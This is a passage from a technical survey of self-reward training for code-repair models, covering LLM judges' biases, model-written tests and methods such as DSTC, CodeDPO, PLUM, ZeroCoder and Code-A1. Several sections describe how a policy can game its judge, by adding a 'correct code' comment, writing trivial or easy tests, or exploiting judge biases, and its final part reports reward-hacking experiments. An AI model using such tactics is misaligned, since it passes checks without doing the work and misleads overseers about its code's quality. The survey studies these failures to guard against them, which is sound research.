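Suppose 30 percent of the policy's patches are correct, and the judge accepts 80 percent of the correct patches and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, it would sort them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Wrong | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Only 24 of the 52 accepted patches (46 percent) are correct, because wrong patches are so common to begin with. Rejections are more reliable, since 42 of the 48 rejected patches (87.5 percent) are wrong.

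Now draw one accepted patch at random as the chosen half of a preference pair, and one rejected patch as the other half. There are four possible results:

- The chosen patch is correct and the rejected one wrong: 24/52 × 42/48 = 40 percent.
- The chosen patch is wrong and the rejected one correct: 28/52 × 6/48 = 7 percent.
- Both are wrong: 28/52 × 42/48 = 47 percent.
- Both are correct: 24/52 × 6/48 = 6 percent.

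The preferred patch is therefore the more correct one in 40 percent of the pairs and the less correct one in 7 percent. In the other 53 percent, the two patches are equally correct.

Correctly ordered pairs outnumber reversed ones by 6 to 1. If a is the share of correct patches that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones, this ratio is

a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)] = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6.

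The ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs doesn't depend on the share of correct patches, so it is the same for easy and hard bugs as long as the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect patches are too. The number of uninformative pairs, in which both patches are correct or both are incorrect, does change. Both patches in a pair must target the same bug, so every pair is uninformative for a bug the policy can't fix. Suppose 60 percent of patches are correct for half of the bugs and none are correct for the rest, which still averages 30 percent. With one pair per bug, only 25 percent of pairs are correctly ordered, 4 percent are reversed, and 71 percent are uninformative.

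Applying the same calculation to measured acceptance rates, again with 30 percent of patches correct, gives:

| Judge and test | Accepted patches that are correct (%) | Pairs in the right order (%) | Reversed (%) | Equal correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java (Crupi and colleagues) | 38 | 31 | 12 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval (Jin and Chen) | 52 | 40 | 11 | 49 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval (Jin and Chen) | 93 | 83 | 1 | 16 |

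Pairing the highest-scoring patch with the lowest, as Yuan and colleagues did, can improve on random pairing if higher-scoring patches are more likely to be correct. It can't help when every patch for a bug is wrong.

If the judge tends to prefer some surface feature, pairs of equally wrong patches push the policy towards that feature. These pairs would do limited harm if the judge chose at random, because the labels would tend to cancel out over many bugs.

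### Comments, names and extra code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such features matter. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner contest problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution written by people, and removed all comments from the solutions. They then changed the code without altering its behaviour and asked six models to judge it again. One change added a comment with the words "correct code". The table shows the share of Python solutions that each of four models accepted without and with the comment.

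| Judge | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Wrong solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 → 92.2 | 36.9 → 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 → 88.1 | 36.5 → 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 → 82.8 | 19.3 → 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 → 83.3 | 16.5 → 41.9 |

If every patch carried the comment, the ranking might not get much worse. Llama's accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong solutions, even rose from 66 to 71 percent. The ranking becomes less reliable when only some patches have the comment. Llama accepted 42 percent of wrong solutions with it, nearly as many as the 49 percent of correct solutions it accepted without it. A policy trained on these judgements can get a higher score by writing the comment instead of fixing the bug.

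Comments can hurt correct code too. When they described the wrong task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 86.5 to 59.8 percent.

Removing comments before judging is an obvious defence, and it lowered average accuracy across twelve judges by only about one percentage point when Jiang and colleagues tried it. But it leaves the variable names and the code itself, which can also mislead a judge. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with 24 random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48 percent of the wrong Python solutions, up from 36.5 percent. Adding eight functions that the program never called raised the figure to 53 percent. Adding only one such function had no consistent effect across judges and languages.

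Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict, without running them, reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong solutions from 11.7 to 6.7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python. It also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6 to 66.8 percent, mostly because the judge rejected more correct solutions.

### Order and labels in pairwise choices

Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the patches. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, moving the correct answer from first to second place changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer, while Qwen3-32B's preference depended on the task. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree removes most of this problem, though it discards some pairs.

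Even verdicts that stay the same when the two options are swapped can differ from what developers want. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers who had chosen between two pieces of model-written code during real work. Counting only verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, the best judge agreed with developers on 68 percent of code completions, 67 percent of chat answers and 56 percent of requested edits, which are the closest of the three to repair. People also disagreed about edits. On a sample of 30, the majority of annotators matched the original developer's choice 67 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement with preferences, which include matters such as clarity, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge can tell working code from broken code.

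Text around the code can also affect a judge's choice. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, attached short notes to the two answers without changing the code. In a test that included a note about an answer's "rich formatting and engaging trivia", a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests fell from 77.5 to 62.5 percent. A self-reward system can leave out such notes, but it still needs a judge that answers in the required format, which small models may not do reliably. In the same study, a small general-purpose Qwen model used the format only about 44 percent of the time, often writing until it ran out of room, while a slightly smaller model specialised in code used it about 99 percent of the time.

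### Asking for explanations

Jin and Chen found that asking a judge to justify its verdict often makes it reject more code, whether or not the code is wrong. They compared three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and, if the verdict was "no", a corrected version. GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of correct HumanEval solutions with the first prompt, 58.5 percent with the second and 73.2 percent with the third. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the rates were 35.9, 74.1 and 87.9 percent.

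The effect varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on HumanEval rose only from 26.2 to 36.0 percent over the three prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1 rejected slightly fewer correct solutions when they had to explain, but more when they also had to supply a fix.

These results are consistent with the finding that judges do better when they reason first, because Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation. The third prompt also asked for more work only after a "no", which may have made "no" seem like the expected answer. In nearly half of 4,190 false rejections, the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong, usually without giving a counterexample. In another 14 percent, it invented a requirement.

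For training pairs, over-rejection is less harmful than over-acceptance. When GPT-4o had to explain its HumanEval verdicts, it accepted 41.5 percent of the correct solutions and none of the buggy ones. If 30 percent of patches are correct, 80 percent of the pairs from such a judge are in the right order and none are reversed, much as with the verdict-only prompt. But the judge produces fewer pairs, because it accepts only 12 patches in 100, compared with 24 under the verdict-only prompt. With four samples per bug, it accepts at least one patch for 41 percent of bugs instead of 66 percent.

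Asking for an explanation can also make a weaker judge less accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs from 3.6 to 2.2.

### Does a model favour its own code?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond what their quality deserves. Crupi and colleagues measured it on code with a bias coefficient. For judge J and a set of n functions from one author,

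bias = (Σ Jᵢ − Σ Oᵢ) / n,

where Jᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts function i, and Oᵢ is 1 if the function passes its tests. A coefficient of +0.20 means that the judge accepted 20 more functions per hundred than passed. Zero means that the judge's mistakes balance out, even if it makes many of them. The table gives the Java results for five of the eight judges, with the average of seven coefficients for the other models' code. The remaining three judged too poorly for their coefficients to mean much.

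| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.45 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |

Only GPT-4-turbo judged its own code significantly differently from other models' code, and Crupi and colleagues rated the difference as negligible in size. All five models judged model-written code leniently, though three were less lenient with their own.

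The coefficient in the human column could not be above zero, because every human function in the study passed its tests. The value of −0.47 means only that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47 percent of the human solutions, compared with 28 percent of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. Problem difficulty could also explain the gap, since people had solved every problem and the models' correct solutions probably came from the easier ones. Either way, a self-judging policy that compares its own patches with a developer's fix could rank the developer's fix lower.

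A model may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations with gold labels, which are outside checks of correctness. For code, these were test results on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stronger tests. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On problems that exactly one of the two models had solved, a judge's preference for its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

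Much of the self-preference was legitimate. When the largest Qwen and Llama models favoured their own answers on the code and factual benchmarks, they were right 81 to 89 percent of the time. Models that wrote better code also judged it better, with a correlation of 0.90 across models. But when a large model's own code was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own roughly 50 to 75 percent of the time. Both findings can hold because strong models are wrong less often. The second is a problem for self-reward, since a good judge matters most on the bugs the policy gets wrong. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

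Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the same idea into a formula for general questions. If δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards itself, then the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ). Their measure is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

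Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, by the gold judges' standard. It preferred its own 52.3 percent of the time, while the gold judges, three other models whose verdicts the researchers combined, preferred them 54.5 percent of the time. The gold judges are fallible and agreed with human annotators on 74 percent of a sample of 100. Test results are a more reliable standard for code, although an overfitted patch can still pass the tests.

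Poor judging can also look like self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared each judge's votes for itself with its votes for another model. Only 51 percent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant in this comparison.

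Stronger models may not favour their own answers any less. Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two outside judges had rated almost equal, and found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones and sometimes more biased. Both studies used general questions, so their results may not hold for code.

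### When every patch comes from the same model

In the usual self-reward loop, the policy wrote all the patches, so a bonus for its own work goes to each of them. If two patches have true qualities Q₁ and Q₂ and each gets the same bonus b, the judge's preference depends on

(Q₁ + b) − (Q₂ + b) = Q₁ − Q₂.

The bonus cancels out, so the judge ranks the patches in the same order as it would without the bonus. But the bonus still has an effect wherever the loop uses the score itself. With yes/no verdicts, it makes the judge accept some wrong patches that it would otherwise reject. On a five-point scale, it can push several patches up to 5, where they tie. It can also inflate the average score, which matters to anyone using that average to decide when to stop training.

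The self-preference bonus doesn't cancel if some of the policy's patches resemble its usual output more than others. Judges appear to respond partly to style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, the self-preference measure for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent. A policy that writes the overfitted leap-year patch nine times out of ten may give that patch a larger bonus than the correct one, which it rarely writes. If so, self-preference could reverse the label even though the same model wrote both patches.

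## Scoring patches with tests the model writes

When the policy runs a test on two of its patches, the result depends on what the patches do, so a familiar style or a comment that says "correct code" can't change it. But the policy also wrote the test, which may check for the wrong behavior.

### What running the code adds

To reject the overfitted leap-year patch by reading it, the policy has to work out what the code returns for 2000, determine what it should return, and compare the two. When the policy runs a test, the interpreter computes the return value and makes the comparison without mistakes, so the policy only has to determine the expected value. The interpreter also rejects the patch with the missing parenthesis every time.

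The policy may be able to give the right answer for one input even if it can't write the general rule. Its training data probably includes many texts that mention 29 February 2000, so it could write a test that requires a leap-year function to return True for 2000 and still write a patch that returns False. Running the test against the patch exposes the contradiction. The policy can then correct its code using information it learned in training but didn't apply in the patch.

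Scoring patches with the model's own tests only works if the test and the patch don't contain the same mistake. Suppose a policy misreads a task in 20 percent of its patches and 20 percent of its tests. If the mistakes are independent, a misread patch is paired with a test containing the same misreading one time in five, and a few more tests will usually expose it. But if the policy makes the same mistake every time, the mistake will be in all of its tests, just as it would be in all of a judge's scores.

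In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often models write tests that catch faults in their own code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each of a large set of Python tasks. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, excluding any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they used the faulty solution that was hardest to catch. The tests detected about 14 percent of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code, and 25 percent when it wrote them before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

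Part of the problem is that the model copies the behaviour of code it can see. A self-reward system can avoid this by having the policy write tests from the task description alone, but tests written this way still missed three quarters of these faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen subtle faults, but those are also the ones a repair policy most needs to catch.

### How DSTC picks a pair

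*DSTC* tries to get reliable preference pairs out of unreliable tests. The policy writes several programs and several tests for each task, and the system runs every program against every test. Three of each might give these results:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| Code B | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2 |
| Code C | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |
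| Programs that pass | 2 | 1 | 3 | |

DSTC then makes four choices:

1. The chosen code is the program that passes the most tests, which is A.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that A passes. Only one program passes test 2, so DSTC takes that.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails. Every program passes test 3, so it doesn't qualify, and DSTC takes test 1.
4. The rejected code is the program with the fewest passes among those that fail test 1, which is C.

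The chosen response is code A followed by test 2, and the rejected response is code C followed by test 1. In each response, a fixed sentence between the code and the test says that the code should satisfy the test. Code A passes test 2 and code C fails test 1, so the preference label is correct in that narrow sense even if a test is wrong.

DSTC sees only the passes and failures, and two quite different sets of leap-year patches produce the table above:

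| | If test 2 is right | If test 2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1900 → False | 1900 → False |
| Test 2 | 2000 → True | 2000 → False |
| Test 3 | 2024 → True | 2024 → True |
| Code A | Correct patch | Overfitted patch |
| Code B | Overfitted patch | Correct patch |
| Code C | A patch that excludes multiples of 400 instead of 100 | The original, unrepaired function |

In the first case, DSTC trains the policy on the correct rule and a good test for it. In the second, code A and test 2 both treat century years as never being leap years. The chosen response is the overfitted patch with a test that asserts its error, and training makes both more likely. The correct patch appears in neither half of the pair. If the policy writes new tests for another round, they will be more likely to contain the same error.

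Wrong programs that pass the model's own tests are common. For one of the datasets used in *DSTC*, StarCoder2, a 15-billion-parameter code model, wrote both the programs and the tests used to check them. When the researchers evaluated the programs with a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, only 48 percent were rated correct. This is an estimate, because the larger model also makes mistakes.

The researchers also checked DSTC's pairs with tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The chosen program passed in 51.9 percent of pairs and the rejected one in 16.7 percent. In 36.9 percent of pairs, the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed. These figures imply that about 1.7 percent of pairs were reversed, with the rejected program passing and the chosen one failing (36.9 − (51.9 − 16.7) = 1.7). In the other 61 percent, both programs passed or both failed. With a simpler baseline, 26.2 percent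 of pairs were in the right order and about 4.2 percent were reversed. DSTC therefore raised the ratio of correctly ordered to reversed pairs from about 6 to 1 to more than 20 to 1.

The gains from training were small. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, rose from 72.0 to 74.4 percent on HumanEval, or four more of its 164 problems. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems but stricter tests, it rose from 62.2 to 66.5 percent, or seven more problems. DPO without DSTC's selection rule lowered the HumanEval score to 70.1 percent but did slightly better than DSTC on MBPP. Leaving the tests out of the responses also gave lower scores on HumanEval and slightly higher ones on MBPP.

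### CodeDPO ranks code and tests together

Counting passes gives a bad test as much influence as a good one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, instead gave more weight to tests that well-supported programs pass, much as the search algorithm PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. Every program c and test t starts with a score S of 1, and each round updates the scores:

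S(c) ← (1 − d) · S(c) + d · (sum of the scores of the tests that c passes)

S(t) ← (1 − d) · S(t) + d · (sum of the scores of the programs that pass t)

The number d, between 0 and 1, sets how much each round changes the scores. In the paper's worked example, program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 1, and program 3 passes only test 3. Programs 2 and 3 would tie if ranked by the number of tests passed. With d at 0.5 and the test scores updated first, two rounds give the three programs scores of 2.69, 1.75 and 1. Program 2 moves ahead of program 3 because program 1 also passes test 1, which raises that test's score.

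On HumanEval, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' real accuracy, compared with 0.77 for counting. But the method can't correct the mistake in the leap-year example. The overfitted patch passes every test that the correct patch passes, plus the incorrect test, so it ranks first however much weight each test gets.

Adding a correct test for 2000 might not help either. If nine of the policy's ten patches are overfitted, nine pass the wrong test and only one passes the correct one. The wrong test therefore gets the higher score, which raises the scores of the overfitted patches. Mutual ranking reduces the effect of scattered errors but reinforces common ones. Methods that reward agreement among sampled programs share this risk.

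In CodeDPO, DeepSeekCoder-V2 wrote 15 programs and 15 tests for each task, and the resulting preference pairs were used to train other models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper describes its scores as "self-validation", although the trained models did not validate their own programs. Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, rose from 73.2 to 83.5 percent on HumanEval, solving 17 more problems.

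Much of the improvement may come from learning to imitate DeepSeekCoder-V2. The researchers compared CodeDPO with plain supervised training on the best-ranked programs, using three models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned:

| Model | Start | Trained on best-ranked programs only | CodeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 31.5 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 48.8 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 47.6 | 56.1 | 59.8 |

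These are HumanEval scores in percent. For all three models, supervised training alone accounted for at least 70 percent of the gain. The preference labels still mattered, because training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on randomly ordered pairs lowered its score to 21.3 percent.

### PLUM takes its tests from a stronger model

In *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes the programs and GPT-4 writes the tests. GPT-4 also writes a reference solution along with each set of tests, and PLUM keeps the tests only if that solution passes them. This check removed 36 percent of the test sets for one collection of tasks and more than half for two others. It can't remove a test that shares a mistake with GPT-4's solution.

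The policy then writes at least 20 programs per task. Programs that pass every test become chosen examples, and those that run but fail at least one become rejected examples. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from programs individually marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

The table compares the three methods. All of these starting models had already had supervised fine-tuning.

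| Method | Programs from | Tests from | Model trained | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC, with DPO | The policy | The policy | StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | 72.0 → 74.4 | 62.2 → 66.5 |
| CodeDPO | DeepSeekCoder-V2 | DeepSeekCoder-V2 | Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 73.2 → 83.5 | 68.3 → 76.2 |
| PLUM, with KTO | The policy | GPT-4 | Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 76.8 → 80.5 | 70.7 → 73.8 |

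The two papers that used Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B reported starting HumanEval scores for it that differ by 3.6 points, so small differences between the methods' results are weak evidence that one method is better. Only DSTC had the policy write both the programs and the tests.

PLUM gives the clearest evidence that a policy's own failures are useful. Across six fine-tuned models, KTO raised the average of four scores by 1.0 to 4.8 points. Fine-tuning on only the programs that passed helped two of the models, made almost no difference to one and harmed three. PLUM also tried replacing the policy's failures with correct programs that had bugs planted in them, such as a swapped operator. All four models tested this way ended up below their starting scores. However, finding the policy's own failures required GPT-4's tests.

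### ZeroCoder trains one model to write both

As a model improves at writing code, more and more of its wrong programs can pass if the tests are weak. ZeroCoder, by Fan and colleagues, trains one model as both coder and tester. At each step, the model writes eight programs and eight tests for a problem, and the system runs every program against every test. The model writes the tests from the problem statement alone, so it can't copy mistakes from the code.

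A selection rule then picks the programs that are probably correct. Each selected program gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The reward for a test is

reward = agreement + λ · mutation score + format,

where the terms mean the following:

- Agreement is 1 if a randomly drawn selected program passes the test, and 0 otherwise.
- The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test catches. Mutants are copies of the selected program with small automatic changes.
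- Format is −1 if the test can't run, and 0 otherwise.
- λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the tester first learns to write valid tests and then more demanding ones.

The mutation score stops the tester from getting a full score with a test such as `assert True`, which every program passes. Suppose the selected program is the correct leap-year patch and a mutant changes 400 to 401. A test for 2024 passes on both versions, but a test that expects True for 2000 fails on the mutant.

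The researchers trained each model with GRPO on problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises and contest problems. They first ran each starting model on all 5,000 problems and kept those where its results varied enough to be useful for training, which left between 990 and 1,396 problems per model. The table gives average scores on six sets of code-writing problems.

| Model | Start | Tester not trained | ZeroCoder, no labels | ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems | Ground-truth solutions and tests |
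|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0 | 16.6–17.1 | 18.8–20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 29.6–30.3 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7 | 31.1–32.9 | 35.1–39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

In the fully label-free version, the only outside information is the problem statements and the results of running the code. All three models improved in this version, while training the coder on tests from an untrained tester lowered every score. However, that comparison changes both the tester and the reward rule. With the untrained tester, a program had to pass every test to earn a reward, so one wrong test could reject a correct program, whereas ZeroCoder's selection rules can tolerate some wrong tests. A cleaner experiment removed only the mutation score, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.2 to 35.3 in the version with ten labelled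 problems.

The range in the label-free column comes from four versions of the selection rule. For the largest model, two settings of the B4 rule gave 39.8 and 36.3. A team without labelled problems could not reliably tell which setting was better. B4 also assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which is false whenever the policy's programs and tests contain the same error.

Ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and reference tests, are largely enough to choose a setting for the selection rule. Before every training step, the system tries 80 settings and uses the one that most often picks correct programs on these problems. The best setting can change during training because the quality of the model's programs and tests changes. A fixed rule can therefore lose accuracy, which Fan and colleagues call "selector drift". They also rewarded the model directly on the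 ten problems and did the same when testing fixed rules, but the best fixed rule reached only 37.4 for the largest model.

The tests became more demanding, but not always more accurate. In the label-free run that reached 39.8, the share of mutants they caught on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, rose from 6.2 to 20.1 percent, while the share of tests that a correct solution passed fell from 84.4 to 75.2 percent.

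### Code-A1 sets a separate tester against the coder

Reading a patch helps a model that writes tests find the patch's weak points, but the model may also copy the patch's errors into its tests. A single model rewarded for both writing code and testing it can also write easy tests so that its own code passes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two models with opposite goals. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tests, and the test model gets a higher reward when they fail.

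The code model and the test model start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model and train with GRPO on 9,688 hard problems. For each problem, the code model writes eight programs. The test model reads the problem and one of the programs, and writes sets of five tests aimed at that program. A record called the Mistake Book stores the tests that earlier programs failed, and keeps them until the code model learns to pass them.

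If the Mistake Book has tests for a problem, the code model's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests. The test model's reward is

R = α · (share of valid tests) + (1 − α) · (P_old − P_new + 1) / 2,

where P_old and P_new are the program's pass rates on the old and new tests. If there are no old tests, 1 − P_new replaces the second fraction, and the code model's reward is just P_new. The researchers set α to 0.5. With α at 0, the test model had little reason to predict correct answers and training became unstable, while with α at 1 it wrote trivial tests.

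Code-A1 checks the model's tests against a reference solution, which comes with every training problem. The system runs each test's input through that solution, discards inputs that cause an error, and replaces any wrong expected result with the right one. Suppose the test model reads the overfitted leap-year patch and writes a test that expects False for 2000. The reference solution returns True, so the system corrects the test and the patch fails. This removes the error that caused DSTC to go wrong in the leap-year example, so the test model only has to find an input that reveals the fault.

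The corrections probably matter a great deal. On a separate test-writing benchmark, training raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter test model's own tests from 27.7 to 36.8 percent, so most were still wrong.

The next table gives the average code-writing score on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that use many Python libraries.

| Model size | Start | Trained on human-annotated tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
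|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beat training on fixed human-annotated tests by 0.4 to 1.0 points, so those fixed tests alone provide most of the improvement. Letting the test model see the program seems to help. When the researchers hid the program from the smaller test model, the 1.5-billion-parameter code model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00.

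In one of their examples, the task was to list all the different sets of three numbers in an array that add up to a target. An early program passed all the human-annotated tests but could return the same set more than once. The test model learned to write tests using arrays with many repeated numbers, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the fault.

### What changes for repair

All five of these methods trained models to write new code from a description. In repair, the policy also has a faulty program, and a test that exposes the bug must fail on that program and pass on the fixed one. The policy can check only the first half of this, because it doesn't have the fixed program yet. For the leap-year bug, there are four possibilities:

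| Test | Original function | Fixed function | What the test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 → False | Fail | Pass | Exposes the bug |
| 1900 → True | Pass | Fail | Treats the bug as correct behaviour |
| 2000 → True | Pass | Pass | Checks that the patch keeps behaviour that was already right |
| 2000 → False | Fail | Fail | Demands behaviour that is wrong in both versions |

For this bug, keeping only the tests that fail on the original function would make the labels worse. The original function handled 2000 correctly and the overfitted patch broke it, so the filter discards the right test for 2000, which is the only test in the table that rejects the overfitted patch and accepts the correct one. It also keeps the wrong test for 2000, which favours the overfitted patch. A repair system therefore needs tests that show the bug has gone and tests that show nothing else has changed.

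The original program can help with the second kind, since it behaves correctly on most inputs. The system could run the original and patched programs on many inputs and flag any patch that changes the results. Some of those changes will be the repair itself, so the policy still has to identify them.

Seeing the faulty code also makes it harder for models to write good tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, covering 233 real bugs. They ran each test on both the faulty and the fixed version. When shown the faulty code, the models wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour and fewer that exposed it than when shown the fixed code. A policy that sees the faulty code while writing its tests therefore risks rewarding patches that keep the bug.

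In one case, a Java method should have treated two pieces of text as equal whenever they contained the same characters. The faulty version returned false if they were stored as different types of object. A model that read this code wrote a test expecting false. That test would reject a correct patch and accept one that left the bug in place.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model first write a description of what the method was meant to do, and then write tests from the description without seeing the code. For the text comparison, this produced a test that exposed the bug. Adding the description didn't help much when the model could still see the code. The description can also include the bug, since the model writes it after reading the faulty code, but Zhao and colleagues prompted the model to look for logical mistakes and missing checks first.

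Test coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs, is not a good way to pick out useful tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found that coverage can be a moderate guide to bug detection when models write tests from working code, but that coverage of a faulty program doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect its bug. For example, if a leap-year function wrongly returns True for 1900, a test that expects True for that year runs the whole function and passes.

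If a developer has already fixed the bug, a system can run every test on the buggy and fixed code and keep only the accurate tests, much as Code-A1 does with its reference solutions. The labels would then depend on the developer's fix. Self-play systems that plant bugs in working programs don't need such a fix because they start with the correct version.

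## When the model learns to please its own judge

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's mistakes more common, because training favours every kind of patch that scores well, including patches that score well by mistake. If this goes far enough, the result is reward hacking, where the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't. In the self-reward loop, the policy gives its own patches higher and higher scores, while an independent check finds the same number of correct patches as before, or fewer.

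Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

J(x, y) = r(x, y) + B(y) + ε,

where r is the answer's true quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of r stays level or falls.

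In an early demonstration that involved no training, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times each, using scores and advice from a second copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, but human graders' scores fell in the last round. A third copy, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier exchange, scored the essays much as people did, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange rather than from how GPT-3.5 graded essays in general. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model, as they are in self-reward training.

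### Why training finds rare mistakes

Suppose 1 patch in 100 has a feature that makes the judge overrate it, such as a confident comment. If the policy writes 16 patches for each bug, about 15 percent of bugs get at least one patch with that feature. That patch gets the top score and becomes the chosen patch in a preference pair. Training on these pairs makes the feature more common, so in the next round it appears among the patches for more bugs.

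The e^(r/β) multiplier from the derivation of DPO shows how large this effect can be. If the comment adds 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. Patches with the comment would grow from 1 percent of the policy's output to 60 percent, even if they were correct no more often than the rest. A judge that misgrades 1 in 100 of the starting policy's patches would do very well in a test on them, but the result would be little evidence of how well it grades later patches.

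Wang and colleagues observed this process by adding known biases to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They tracked the score without the bonus as a measure of quality. The table shows when hacking began in six runs. An odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

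| Training prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| General instructions | A particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| General instructions | Praise for the answer itself | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
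| Health questions | Praise for the answer itself | 0.57 | 460 |

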